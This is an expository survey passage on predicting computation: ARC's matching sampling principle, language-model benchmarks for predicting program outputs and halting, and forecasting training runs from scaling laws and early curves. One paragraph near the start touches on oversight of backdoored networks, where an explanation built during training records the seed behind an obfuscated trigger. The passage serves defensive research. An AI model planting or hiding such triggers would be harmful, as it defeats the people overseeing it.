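The Alignment Research Center conjectures that mechanistic estimates can do at least as well as sampling for any network, including a trained one. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* calls this the *matching sampling principle*. For any type of network there should be an estimator, and for any setting of the weights θ a short explanation of the network's structure, no longer than about the size of θ itself. Given the weights and the explanation, the estimator should meet three conditions for every N:

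- It takes at most about as long as N runs of the network.
- Its mean squared error is no larger than that of N random samples.
- It is mechanistic.

As stated, the explanation could cheat by simply giving the average output. The full version therefore divides the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator has to estimate the average over x for a random c, and a short explanation has no room for the answer to every c. The error condition becomes

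average over c of (estimate − true average)² ≤ (1/N) × average over c of the variance of the output.

This is again a condition on the average error, so an estimator that meets it may still be far off for some contexts.

The argument for the principle resembles the no-coincidence principle. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple heuristic predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the 2¹⁰⁰ cases were unrelated, chance couldn't plausibly produce a gap this large, so the gap should have a cause that an explanation can describe. Perhaps different parts of the circuit reuse the same input bits, which makes them correlated, or perhaps only the first ten bits matter and 49% of their 1,024 settings happen to give 1. In the second case, the explanation would identify those ten bits, and the estimator would check all 1,024 settings.

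If the estimator has time to check only 512 settings, it counts the rest as 50–50. Its error is then somewhat smaller than that of 512 random samples, but of the same order. The Alignment Research Center therefore expects only to match sampling in the worst case. It hopes for much larger gains on trained networks, which should have more structure to exploit. The random-network results are consistent with this, but random weights have no special structure to describe, so the results test only a case where no explanation is needed.

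An explanation is little use if no one can find it. A version of the principle that is much more useful for oversight therefore requires a second program to build the explanation during training, in about the time that training takes. This program could record facts that are infeasible to recover from the finished weights, such as the secret seed behind an obfuscated trigger, but it needs access to the whole training process.

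"Mechanistic" still has no formal definition, and a recent attempt to replace it with a precise condition failed. The condition required an estimator to do slightly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of samples, so the sum of these errors over N = 1, 2, 3, … is infinite. The Alignment Research Center conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always make the corresponding sum finite. Its researchers found estimators that do this for several problems, such as estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula.

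*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample, which the team verified in Lean. It disproves a version of the conjecture about random functions, which makes the general conjecture very likely false. The precise condition was also an imperfect substitute for "mechanistic", since quasi-Monte Carlo methods often meet it but still rely on sampled inputs.

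The counterexample does not rule out the matching sampling principle, which requires only an estimator as good as sampling. Hilton and colleagues regard it as only slight evidence against the principle. But without a formal definition of "mechanistic", nobody can prove or refute the principle as a whole, so researchers have to judge it one type of computation at a time.

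## Language models predicting what a program will print

A mechanistic estimate describes a program's average behaviour over many inputs, but programmers often want to know what one program will do on one input. Researchers test whether language models can predict this from the code alone. Take this Python function:

```python
def f(s):
    out = ""
    for ch in s:
        if ch not in out:
            out = ch + out
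    return out
```

A function that builds a string by putting each new letter at the front and skipping letters it already has returns "nab" for the input "banana". CRUXEval, a benchmark that Alex Gu and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether a model can predict the output of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each on a given input. It also has a reverse task, in which the model gets the output and must find an input that produces it. Other researchers have since built on it with CRUXEval-X, which covers 19 programming languages, and REval, which tests predictions of what happens during a run, such as which line comes next. The original test is now nearly solved. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) measured 99% accuracy for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

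### Longer runs and intermediate values

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes a harder benchmark from October 2026, with 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Most of the programs are solutions to programming contests. One of them reads a string of 0s and 1s and keeps a running total. For the string 00110 it goes through its loop five times and prints 9. For "01" repeated 501 times it goes through the loop 1,002 times and prints 251,502. Each case has four tasks:

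- Predict the final output on an input that gives a short run.
- Predict the final output on an input that gives a longer run.
- Predict the values of certain variables partway through a loop in the longer run.
- Predict the same variables just after that loop ends.

The researchers tested four models, three of them both with and without *reasoning*, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The models couldn't run code or use other tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, counting missing answers as wrong.

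| Model and reasoning | Short run | Long run | Inside loop | After loop | All tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 | 63.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 | 24.5 |
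| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 |

Turning reasoning off lowered the three models' scores by 33 to 55 percentage points, though GPT-5.6 Sol may still have reasoned a little because its "off" is the provider's minimal setting. The drop from short to long runs isn't due only to length, because a longer input also changes which branches the program takes and how large the numbers get. The tasks about variables are harder partly because they require several correct values. In the example, the values after the loop include the final total of 251,502 and two other numbers.

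One program, a library routine for the network simplex algorithm, was too hard for almost every model. The algorithm finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions about the routine correctly, none of them about intermediate values. The other six settings got all 120 wrong. Grading required an exact match of every character, but ignoring stray spaces and line breaks at the start or end of an answer would have made only five more answers correct across all settings. The routine's many branches may be part of the difficulty, but in the rest of the benchmark, code with more branches was not consistently harder to predict.

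### Compounding error

A common explanation for failures on long runs is *compounding error*. If a predictor works through a run step by step and gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. If p is 99.9%, it succeeds on about 90% of 100-step runs, 37% of 1,000-step runs and 0.005% of 10,000-step runs.

This can be tested. If a run succeeds with probability q, a run twice as long should succeed with probability q². The odds of an error then rise by a factor of 1 + 1/q, from (1 − q)/q to (1 − q²)/q², so each doubling of length should at least double them.

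In the 400-case benchmark, the odds of a wrong prediction rose by a factor of only about 1.05 per doubling of run length, with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 1.11. This estimate uses 8,721 predictions on 313 Python programs and adjusts for the model, the task and the peak amount of data the program held. It mostly compares different programs, which can be hard for many other reasons, so it may hide some of the effect of length. Length clearly mattered in comparisons between short and long runs of the same program. Of 2,397 pairs, 528 went from right to wrong on the longer run and 147 went from wrong to right. But the decline still looks too slow for compounding error. The formula predicts a fall from 93% to 77% for a run 3.6 times as long, while the long run in the example has 200 times as many passes through the loop as the short one.

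One likely reason is that a language model doesn't have to carry out every step. In the example, each even-numbered pass adds 2 to the total, and each odd-numbered pass adds one less than its own number. The even passes add 501 × 2, or 1,002, and the odd passes add 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,000, or 250,500, for a total of 251,502. Anyone who spots the pattern in the first ten passes can skip the other 992. Accuracy figures alone can't show how often models take this shortcut.

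Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, tested language models in a way that prevented such shortcuts. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a table of rules. Lima and colleagues generated 116 random machines that halt after 8 to 128 steps. They asked four models for one step at a time and stopped each run at the first mistake. The share of runs without a mistake fell sharply after 20 steps. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four, it was below 25% from step 60 onward. If accuracy per step were constant, 25% at step 60 would mean 97.7% per step, and about 5% of runs would reach step 128 without a mistake, as some did.

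However, the steps weren't independent. A Turing machine's next step depends only on its current state and tape, but the models were more accurate when they also received the whole earlier conversation. Lima and colleagues suggest that the worked steps in that conversation helped the models get the next step right.

Compounding error also fits part of the evidence from arithmetic. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models written procedures in which each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides earlier results. Among models that wrote out their steps, the share of a procedure completed before the first error fell from 89% for 5-step procedures to 28% for 95-step ones. A constant reliability of 96% per step would give 89% and about 25%. The final answers fit less well. Their average accuracy fell from 63% to 20%, but at a constant error rate,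 a single model with 63% accuracy on 5 steps should almost never succeed on 95. An average over many models falls more slowly because strong models still succeed at lengths where weak ones fail. In many failures, models skipped steps or never gave an answer, rather than making an arithmetic mistake. Accuracy fell by another 24 points when steps could use results from up to seven steps back instead of just the previous one.

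With ordinary code the pattern is less regular. Spiess and colleagues counted the loop and branch conditions, or decisions, that each run of a CRUXEval function evaluates. Across 14 models, average accuracy was 58.5% for runs with at most one decision, 47.5% for runs with four, and 33.7% for runs with more than 27. Accuracy was 48.4% for runs with 11 to 15 decisions, though it would have been about 27% at 12 decisions if errors had kept compounding at the rate seen over the first four. Gemini 3 Pro was right more often on runs with more decisions, but this result is based on few errors, because the model got over 99% of these predictions right.

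So compounding error describes models fairly well when they have to write out every step, but the length of a run is a poor guide to whether a model will correctly predict the output of an ordinary program.

### Altered inputs and crashes

A benchmark score is also a poor guide to accuracy on other inputs. Spiess and colleagues made ten small changes to the input of each of 684 CRUXEval functions. GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped from 99% to 80%, and it got every input right for only 56% of the functions. Renaming the variables in the original functions lowered its accuracy to 76%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy hardly changed, at 99% on the altered inputs and 98% after the renaming. GPT-5.2's training data may have included the original benchmark, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The models ran on each provider's default settings, so they may have done very different amounts of reasoning.

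Some altered inputs make a function crash with an error. Given the standard CRUXEval prompt, which doesn't mention errors, GPT-5.2 identified the right error in 15% of these cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 49%. Adding a sentence and an example about errors to the prompt raised these figures to 81% and 98%. But a prompt with both additions and an instruction to track data types reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy on ordinary inputs from 81% to 76%, partly because the model predicted errors that didn't occur. Calibration measured with one prompt may therefore not hold with another.

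### Stated confidence

In these tests, models gave only the output, but a user also needs to know how likely the prediction is to be right. In *Open the Oyster*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked six models for a probability along with each answer. The models were DeepSeek-V3, its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of Qwen3, and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two of the six tasks were CRUXEval's output and input prediction. In the other four, which came from REval, the models predicted whether a line would run, what value a variable would have, which line would come next, and what the function would output.

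Wang and colleagues report an "expected calibration error" for each model, but they calculate it by averaging the gap between each stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), without grouping predictions into bins. On this measure, someone who always says 70% and is right 70% of the time scores 0.42, although these forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Someone who says 100% on the same questions gets a better score, 0.30. The measure therefore rewards overconfidence, and the Brier scores are more informative.

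For output prediction on CRUXEval, DeepSeek-R1 had a Brier score of 0.017. The other five models scored between 0.257 and 0.477, all worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would give. The average confidence and accuracy in the table below are approximate and derived from the reported scores.

| Model and task | Average confidence | Accuracy | Brier score | After Platt scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
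| DeepSeek-R1, output | 98% | 98% | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| DeepSeek-V3, output | 90% | 66% | 0.257 | 0.202 |
| DeepSeek-R1, next line | 93% | 73% | 0.232 | 0.187 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, next line | 95% | 16% | 0.764 | 0.136 |

DeepSeek-R1's excellent score on output prediction is mostly due to its accuracy. A forecaster who gave 98% confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.021. On the harder task of predicting the next line, R1 was almost as confident, but its accuracy was 25 points lower.

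*Platt scaling* is a standard way to correct such overconfidence. It replaces a stated probability p with 1/(1 + e^−(Ap + B)), where A and B are fitted to answers already marked right or wrong. Wang and colleagues split the data into fifths and rescaled each fifth using the A and B fitted to the other four. The Brier scores usually improved, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's on the next-line task fell from 0.764 to 0.136. Their version of calibration error often got worse, as expected, because it gives overconfident predictions better scores. For DeepSeek-V3 on CRUXEval outputs, it rose from 0.337 to 0.418.

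Scaling removes most of the calibration error, but resolution is still low. Across all models and tasks, the scaled probabilities lowered the Brier score by at most 28% compared with a constant forecast, and some were slightly worse than the constant. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on the next-line task, the best available forecast was close to giving every answer a 16% chance of being right. The scaled probabilities fall in a narrow range because the original confidences contained little information about which answers were right. Wang and colleagues worry that this narrowing makes confidence less useful, but if A is positive, the formula keeps the answers in the same order from least to most confident.

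Asking a model to imagine that its answer was wrong and then reconsider its confidence helps if the model is overconfident, but does harm if its high confidence is justified. This prompt lowered DeepSeek-V3's Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.257 to 0.194 on CRUXEval outputs. It raised Qwen3-14B's score from 0.048 to 0.285 when the task was to predict whether a line of code would run.

All six models are old. Newer models have been tested on output prediction, including on the 400-case benchmark, but those tests didn't collect probabilities, so they can't show whether the overconfidence persists.

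### Whether a program will ever stop

Running a program can show that it stops but not that it runs forever, because a program still running after an hour might stop a minute later. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it stops. If such an algorithm existed, someone could use it to write a program that predicts whether it will stop and then does the opposite. A predictor can still be right about most programs that people write.

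In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from SV-COMP, an annual competition for software that checks other software. The models had to say whether each program stops for all possible inputs, and about two-thirds of the programs do. The competition awards 2 points for a correct "stops" and 1 point for a correct "doesn't always stop" with a valid proof. "Unknown" scores 0, as does a correct "doesn't always stop" without a valid proof. A wrong "doesn't always stop" loses 16 points and a wrong "stops" loses 32.

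These rules penalise overconfidence heavily. Answering "stops" has a higher expected score than answering "unknown" only if the probability that the program stops is above 32/34, or 94%. A model needs calibrated probabilities to use this threshold. Sultan and colleagues instead drew ten answers from the model and submitted "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed. This raised Qwen3-32B's score from 225 to 2,895 and GPT-4o's from −5,145 to 546. GPT-5 reached 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 3,448, which would have placed them second and third in the 2025 competition, behind a specialised tool called PROTON.

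A model can make the same mistake ten times, so agreement among its answers doesn't show that it is calibrated. GPT-5's answers agreed on 97% of the programs and GPT-4o's on 70%, but GPT-4o's low score means that some of its unanimous answers were wrong.

The models were much worse at proving their answers. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program doesn't always stop, it gave a valid proof only 41% of the time. At that rate, the answer is worth submitting only if it is more than 97.5% likely to be correct. The competition's complicated proof format was part of the difficulty. Sultan and colleagues also asked for the exact condition on the inputs that makes a program run forever, such as "x is negative and y is 0". Claude Sonnet 4.5 got this right in 87% of attempts on 40 short programs, and in 77% on 40 others whose conditions involved products or squares. Scores also fell as programs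 got longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once.

### Training on execution traces

Language models learn about code mainly by reading it, and most code on the internet comes without a record of what happened when it ran. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters whose training data included such records. The team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the values of the local variables after every line. The model then learned to predict these values line by line.

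In a comparison using smaller models, adding the traces raised accuracy on CRUXEval outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, were 18.6% without traces and 18.4% with them. Predicting what code does and repairing it seem to be partly separate skills.

The full model scored 66.6% when it gave the output directly, 87.7% when it wrote out the whole trace, and 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language. The ordinary reasoning averaged 1,164 tokens, compared with 497 for a trace. In a closely related test, about 97% of the individual states in the traces were exactly right. A trace has roughly 20 states, so if errors were independent, only about half the traces would be free of them. But 88% ended in the right output, so the errors must cluster, probably because one wrong value makes later states wrong too.

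Predicting the output of contest programs is harder. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) asked Code World Model to write solutions to contest problems and then predict what its solutions would print. The released version was right 57.7% of the time on one problem set. Further training that rewarded correct predictions raised this to 85.0%, or to 80.2% when the model was also learning to solve the problems.

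The predictions were good enough to be useful. A model can write several solutions, predict what each will print on the example tests, and submit the one it predicts will pass the most. It can also use the predictions to revise a single solution. The model solved 63.2% of the problems in this set with predicted outputs as feedback and 65.3% with the real outputs. A similar model without feedback solved 60.8%. The main weakness was heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers or computing logarithms.

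### The cost of a prediction

Most of the predictions in these studies take far more computation than running the program. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) timed language models on 115 tasks about formal languages, such as checking whether a string follows a given set of rules. Ordinary programs solved each task in under a millisecond. The language models took between 10,000 and 350,000 times as long, and the most accurate one, OpenAI's o3, got 28% of the tasks completely right.

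The Turing machine experiment was similarly expensive. Simulating a machine with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.71 on average when the model received the full conversation at each step. No machine runs for more than 128 steps, which an ordinary computer can carry out in a tiny fraction of a second.

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so Code World Model needs about 64 billion operations per token and 32 trillion for a 497-token trace. Predicting a program's output this way therefore takes less computation than running it only if the program would run for roughly an hour on a single processor core that does 10 billion operations a second, and CRUXEval functions finish in far less than a second.

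Simulating a program line by line doesn't save computation even when the program is slow, because the trace gets longer with the run. The model saves computation only if it skips most of the steps, as in the running-total example, or answers without working through the run at all. Direct answers are the least accurate, and with minimal reasoning GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on the 400-case benchmark was only 24.5%. These studies therefore measure how well models understand code, but seldom show a saving in computation.

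Prediction can still be worthwhile when a program is unsafe to run or depends on software that is hard to install, or when running it can't answer the question. For termination, the natural comparison is with verification tools, which had up to 15 minutes on four processor cores for each program. Sultan and colleagues write that language models are generally more expensive than these tools, and drawing ten answers multiplies the cost. The savings are clearest for programs that train machine-learning models. A single run on one benchmark of such programs can take up to nine hours, according to Maimon and colleagues.

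## Forecasting a training run from small runs or from its first part

Training a large language model can take months on thousands of processors, so developers want to know how good the model will be before they pay for the full run. They can train much smaller models and extrapolate from the results. Once the large run has started, they can also extrapolate from its early progress.

Researchers most often forecast the *loss*. During *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻³, or 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

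### Extrapolating a scaling law

A *scaling law* is a formula that relates the loss to the size of the run. In a simple version, a run with training compute C ends with the loss

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, while A and α determine how large the rest is and how fast it shrinks.

Suppose three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and end with losses of 3.000, 2.760 and 2.568. The loss falls by 0.240 and then by 0.192, so the second fall is 0.8 times the first. Under the formula, this ratio stays the same for every further tenfold increase in compute, so the next three falls should be 0.154, 0.123 and 0.098. A run with 100,000 units should therefore end at a loss of 2.193. The three small runs together use about 0.1% of that run's compute.

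This forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the 100-unit run had ended just 0.01 higher, the same calculation would give 2.256. Chance alone can cause errors of this size. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.006 in the final losses of small models that differed only in their random seed. If each of the three small runs has an independent error with that standard deviation, an 80% interval for the large run is roughly 2.11 to 2.28. More small runs would narrow the interval.

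The interval allows only for chance variation. It assumes that the formula still holds at a thousand times the compute of the largest small run, and that the large run uses the same training recipe, but recipes change quickly. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined public datasets and model designs from different years and compared the resulting small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. From 2019 to 2025, better data had the same effect as 12 times as much compute, and better model designs had the same effect as 3.7 times as much. A formula fitted to the 2019 recipe would therefore have underestimated how well a 2025 run would perform.

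### From loss to benchmark scores

Benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss. Suppose a model's probability for the right answer to a multiple-choice question rises from 10% to 20% to 30% as the model gets larger, while one wrong answer stays at 25%. The loss on the right answer falls at every step, but the score doesn't change until the last one, when the right answer becomes more likely than the wrong one.

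*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) investigates why small models predict large ones on some benchmarks and not on others. In one test, a developer chooses between two training datasets by training a small model on each and picking the dataset whose model scores higher. *Decision accuracy* is the share of such choices for which the large model trained on the chosen dataset also scores higher. The test covered all 300 pairs of 25 datasets and used models with 60 to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with 1 billion.

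A benchmark's *signal* can be defined as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Its *noise* is how much one model's score varies over the last few checkpoints (saved copies) of its training run, also relative to the average. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models spanned 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints. Scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, were steadier, but models trained on different datasets also scored much more alike.

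Signal and noise each correlated only weakly with decision accuracy, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79. The ratio matters because random error can reverse the ranking of two models when it is large relative to the true difference between them. If two models truly differ by 2 points and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the worse model scores higher about once in 400 comparisons. With a standard deviation of 2 points, this happens about once in four.

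Heineman and colleagues also used scaling laws to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 benchmarks, by predicting its loss on each task and then converting the loss into a score. The prediction error had a correlation of 0.65 with the noise in the large model's own scores, so the noise accounts for about 43% of the variation in error between benchmarks. The error was around 2–3% on four benchmarks with quite different noise, including the general-knowledge test MMLU. Where the large model's score varies by more than that between checkpoints, such a small error is partly luck. A calibrated interval has to be at least as wide as the variation between checkpoints.

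These results don't show how often a stated interval would contain the true score. All 30 predictions are for the same large model, so one unusual feature of its training could affect many of them.

Developers can make the forecasts easier by averaging scores over several checkpoints, dropping noisy parts of a benchmark, or predicting the probability of the right answer instead of the score. Small models may still score near zero on a hard benchmark, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. Zhao and colleagues point to *Hinted scaling laws* (van Adrichem and colleagues, 2026), which proposes giving the small models extra information so that a trend appears.

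### Extrapolating from the start of a run

Zhao and colleagues also built a benchmark, Tea Leaves, to test forecasts made after a run has started. It contains 682 public training runs:

- 150 pretraining runs.
- 150 fine-tuning runs, which train an existing model further on more specific data.
- 150 reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.
- 232 runs of mixed kinds that members of the Hugging Face community had uploaded.

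A forecaster is given the first 20% of a run, usually as ten averages, and predicts a median and an 80% interval for the value at each of eight later points. Language models are also given the run's settings, a description and parts of the training code.

In one very small pretraining run, the loss fell from 11.21 to 6.79 in the first fifth of the run. Claude Opus 5 predicted a final loss of 4.98, with an interval from 4.48 to 5.50, and the actual value was 5.14. Its median forecasts were off by 0.045 on average across the eight points it forecast. Repeating the last observed value would have been off by 1.24. The *skill score* is 1 minus the ratio of these errors, which here is 1 − 0.045/1.24, or 0.96. A perfect forecast scores 1, repeating the last value scores 0, and worse forecasts score below 0. To combine runs, Zhao and colleagues take the geometric mean of the ratios and subtract it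 from 1. For example, ratios of 0.25 and 1.5 have a geometric mean of 0.61, which gives a skill score of 0.39.

The strongest curve-fitting method in the main comparison was LC-PFN, a neural network trained on artificial learning curves to predict the rest of a curve from its first part.

| Forecaster | Loss curves | Reward curves | Community runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
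| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| LC-PFN | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

On the loss curves, which come from the pretraining and fine-tuning runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over LC-PFN is small enough to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.71 from the curve alone, and the extra text didn't help it. An ordinary power law fitted to the ten points scored 0.44.

Language models had a clear advantage on reward curves, where random variation can be as large as the trend. The description and code raised Claude Opus 5's skill on these curves from 0.33 to 0.43. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.15, mainly because it predicted that rewards would keep rising after they had levelled off.

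Community runs were harder to forecast largely because their logs are sparse. The typical log has 7 measurements for every 2% of the run, compared with 59 in the other sets. Zhao and colleagues removed points from the denser curves and added noise to match the community logs. Even the best smooth curve chosen in hindsight then fit the altered curves almost as badly as it fit real community runs.

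Forecasters can also combine a run's early curve with the curves of completed runs. When Zhao and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the full curves of the three most similar runs from a collection of 1,726, its error on loss curves fell by 39%. With a collection of only 17 runs, the error fell by 10%, which could be chance. On 11–16% of the questions, adding the similar runs more than doubled the error.

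Most of the computation for these forecasts goes into the first part of the run. One call to a language model costs a few cents, but observing 20% of a run takes a fifth of the target computation, far more than the small runs in the scaling-law example. On a subset of loss curves, cutting the observed part from 20% to 10% of the run lowered skill from 0.61–0.62 to 0.51–0.54 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and from 0.48 to 0.18 for LC-PFN.

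### Coverage of the intervals

The skill score depends only on the median forecast. The appendices of the Tea Leaves paper also report how often the true value fell inside the 80% intervals, though on different sets of runs.

| Forecaster | Runs tested | Coverage of 80% intervals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Final values of 308 runs | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reward curves | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reward curves | 69% |
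| LC-PFN | Separate set of 350 runs | 53% |
| Small language model trained on past runs | Same 350 runs | 80% |

On loss curves, LC-PFN's medians are nearly as good as those of the best language models, but its intervals are much too narrow. Zhao and colleagues trained the small language model, which has 2 billion parameters, on 8,691 past runs. An earlier version of this model wrote its intervals as text and made them too wide, with 89–93% coverage. Adding a separate output for the intervals lowered coverage to 79% but increased the median's error by 4–17%.

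Extra information can improve a prediction interval without improving the best guess. When the small model also received a run's numerical settings, such as the learning rate, the error of its median hardly changed, but its error on a measure that scores the ends of the interval as well as the median fell by more than half.

Good coverage doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. Zhao and colleagues took 33 groups of comparable runs and used GPT-5.6 Sol's intervals to calculate each run's probability of finishing best in its group. The runs they picked this way had an average probability of about 42%, and 15 of the 33 (45%) finished best, so the probabilities were well calibrated. But picking the run that was ahead after 20% of training was right in 23 groups. A forecaster who followed that rule and always gave the pick a 70% chance would have been just as well calibrated and more informative.

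### Deciding which runs to stop

Developers could save compute by stopping runs that are going to fail, for example because the loss jumps and never recovers. Zhao and colleagues tested whether language models could predict such failures, using 100 failed runs and 200 similar healthy ones. When the failure was 2% of the planned run away, the best models gave the failing run a higher risk than a healthy one about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When it was 10% away, this fell to 61–67%.

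In a more realistic test, each method checked a run up to four times and was allowed to raise a false alarm on one in five healthy runs. Decision trees trained on statistics of the curve caught 41% of the failures, and GPT-5.6 Sol caught 36%. A simple threshold caught 51%, but it used the same criterion that defined 38 of the failures.

The trees saved an average of 20% of the planned compute per failing run, but their false alarms cut an average of 17% from each healthy run. If losing part of a healthy run is as bad as wasting the same compute on a failing one, the trees are worth using only when more than about 46% of runs fail.

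Forecasts were more useful for choosing among healthy pretraining runs. In ten past sets of runs with varied settings, Zhao and colleagues continued only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol expected to finish best. On average, the gap between its final loss and the best in the set was at most 1% of the set's range of final losses. To do as well by continuing the runs that were leading so far, they had to continue a quarter of the runs in one group of sets and half in the other. Compared with that method, using the forecasts reduced total compute by 34% in the first group and 43% in the second. The forecasts brought no such improvement for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

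A run's early curve can't reveal a change that takes effect later. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues froze part of a small model after the first 20% of training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. A rule that always assumes the change is harmful would also have got all 36 right. But GPT-5.6 Sol also estimated the size of the effect, predicting an increase of 0.098 in the loss when the actual increase was 0.116. (Forecasts from code or a description before any training are a separate problem.)

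### The 2026 change in pretraining loss

Tea Leaves covers single runs, while forecasts of AI progress often extend a trend over several years. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published such a trend in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's own code, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of the AI evaluation organisation METR. The three researchers fitted two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

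If compute grew tenfold at regular intervals, a scaling law would predict that progress slows over time. In the worked example, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 80% as much as the one before.

Someone who extended the old line in February 2026 would have expected the loss to fall by about 0.017 by November. The new line gives a fall of 0.117, so the forecast would have been off by 0.10, which is more than the old line falls in four years. An 80% interval would have included the new value only if the forecast's standard error had been about 0.08, and that interval would also have included a rise of 0.08 in the loss.

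Whether a forecaster would have chosen such a wide interval depends on which part of the record they used. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that it then hardly changed for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2. An interval based on the variation after GPT-4 would have been narrow and would almost certainly have missed the 2026 fall. A forecaster who thought another fall like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was possible would have allowed for a drop of 0.08, much closer to what happened. Outsiders couldn't have made either forecast from these figures, because OpenAI published them only after the loss had fallen in 2026.

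These lines relate loss to the date, not to compute, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that a scaling law failed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research and spare compute at once. In the worked example, a developer who stayed at 100 units of compute for two years and then used 10,000 would see no progress and then a sudden fall in loss of 0.277, as the formula predicts. If this explanation is right, the forecaster misjudged when OpenAI would use more compute and better methods. Testing it would require knowing each model's compute and training recipe.

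Part of the pattern could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which can change the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. The test set is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely.

Even an accurate forecast of pretraining loss leaves much of a model's ability uncertain. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In 2026, by contrast, loss departed from its earlier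 trend while two general measures of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers suggest models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens, but this is still a hypothesis.

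## Predicting a machine-learning experiment from its code

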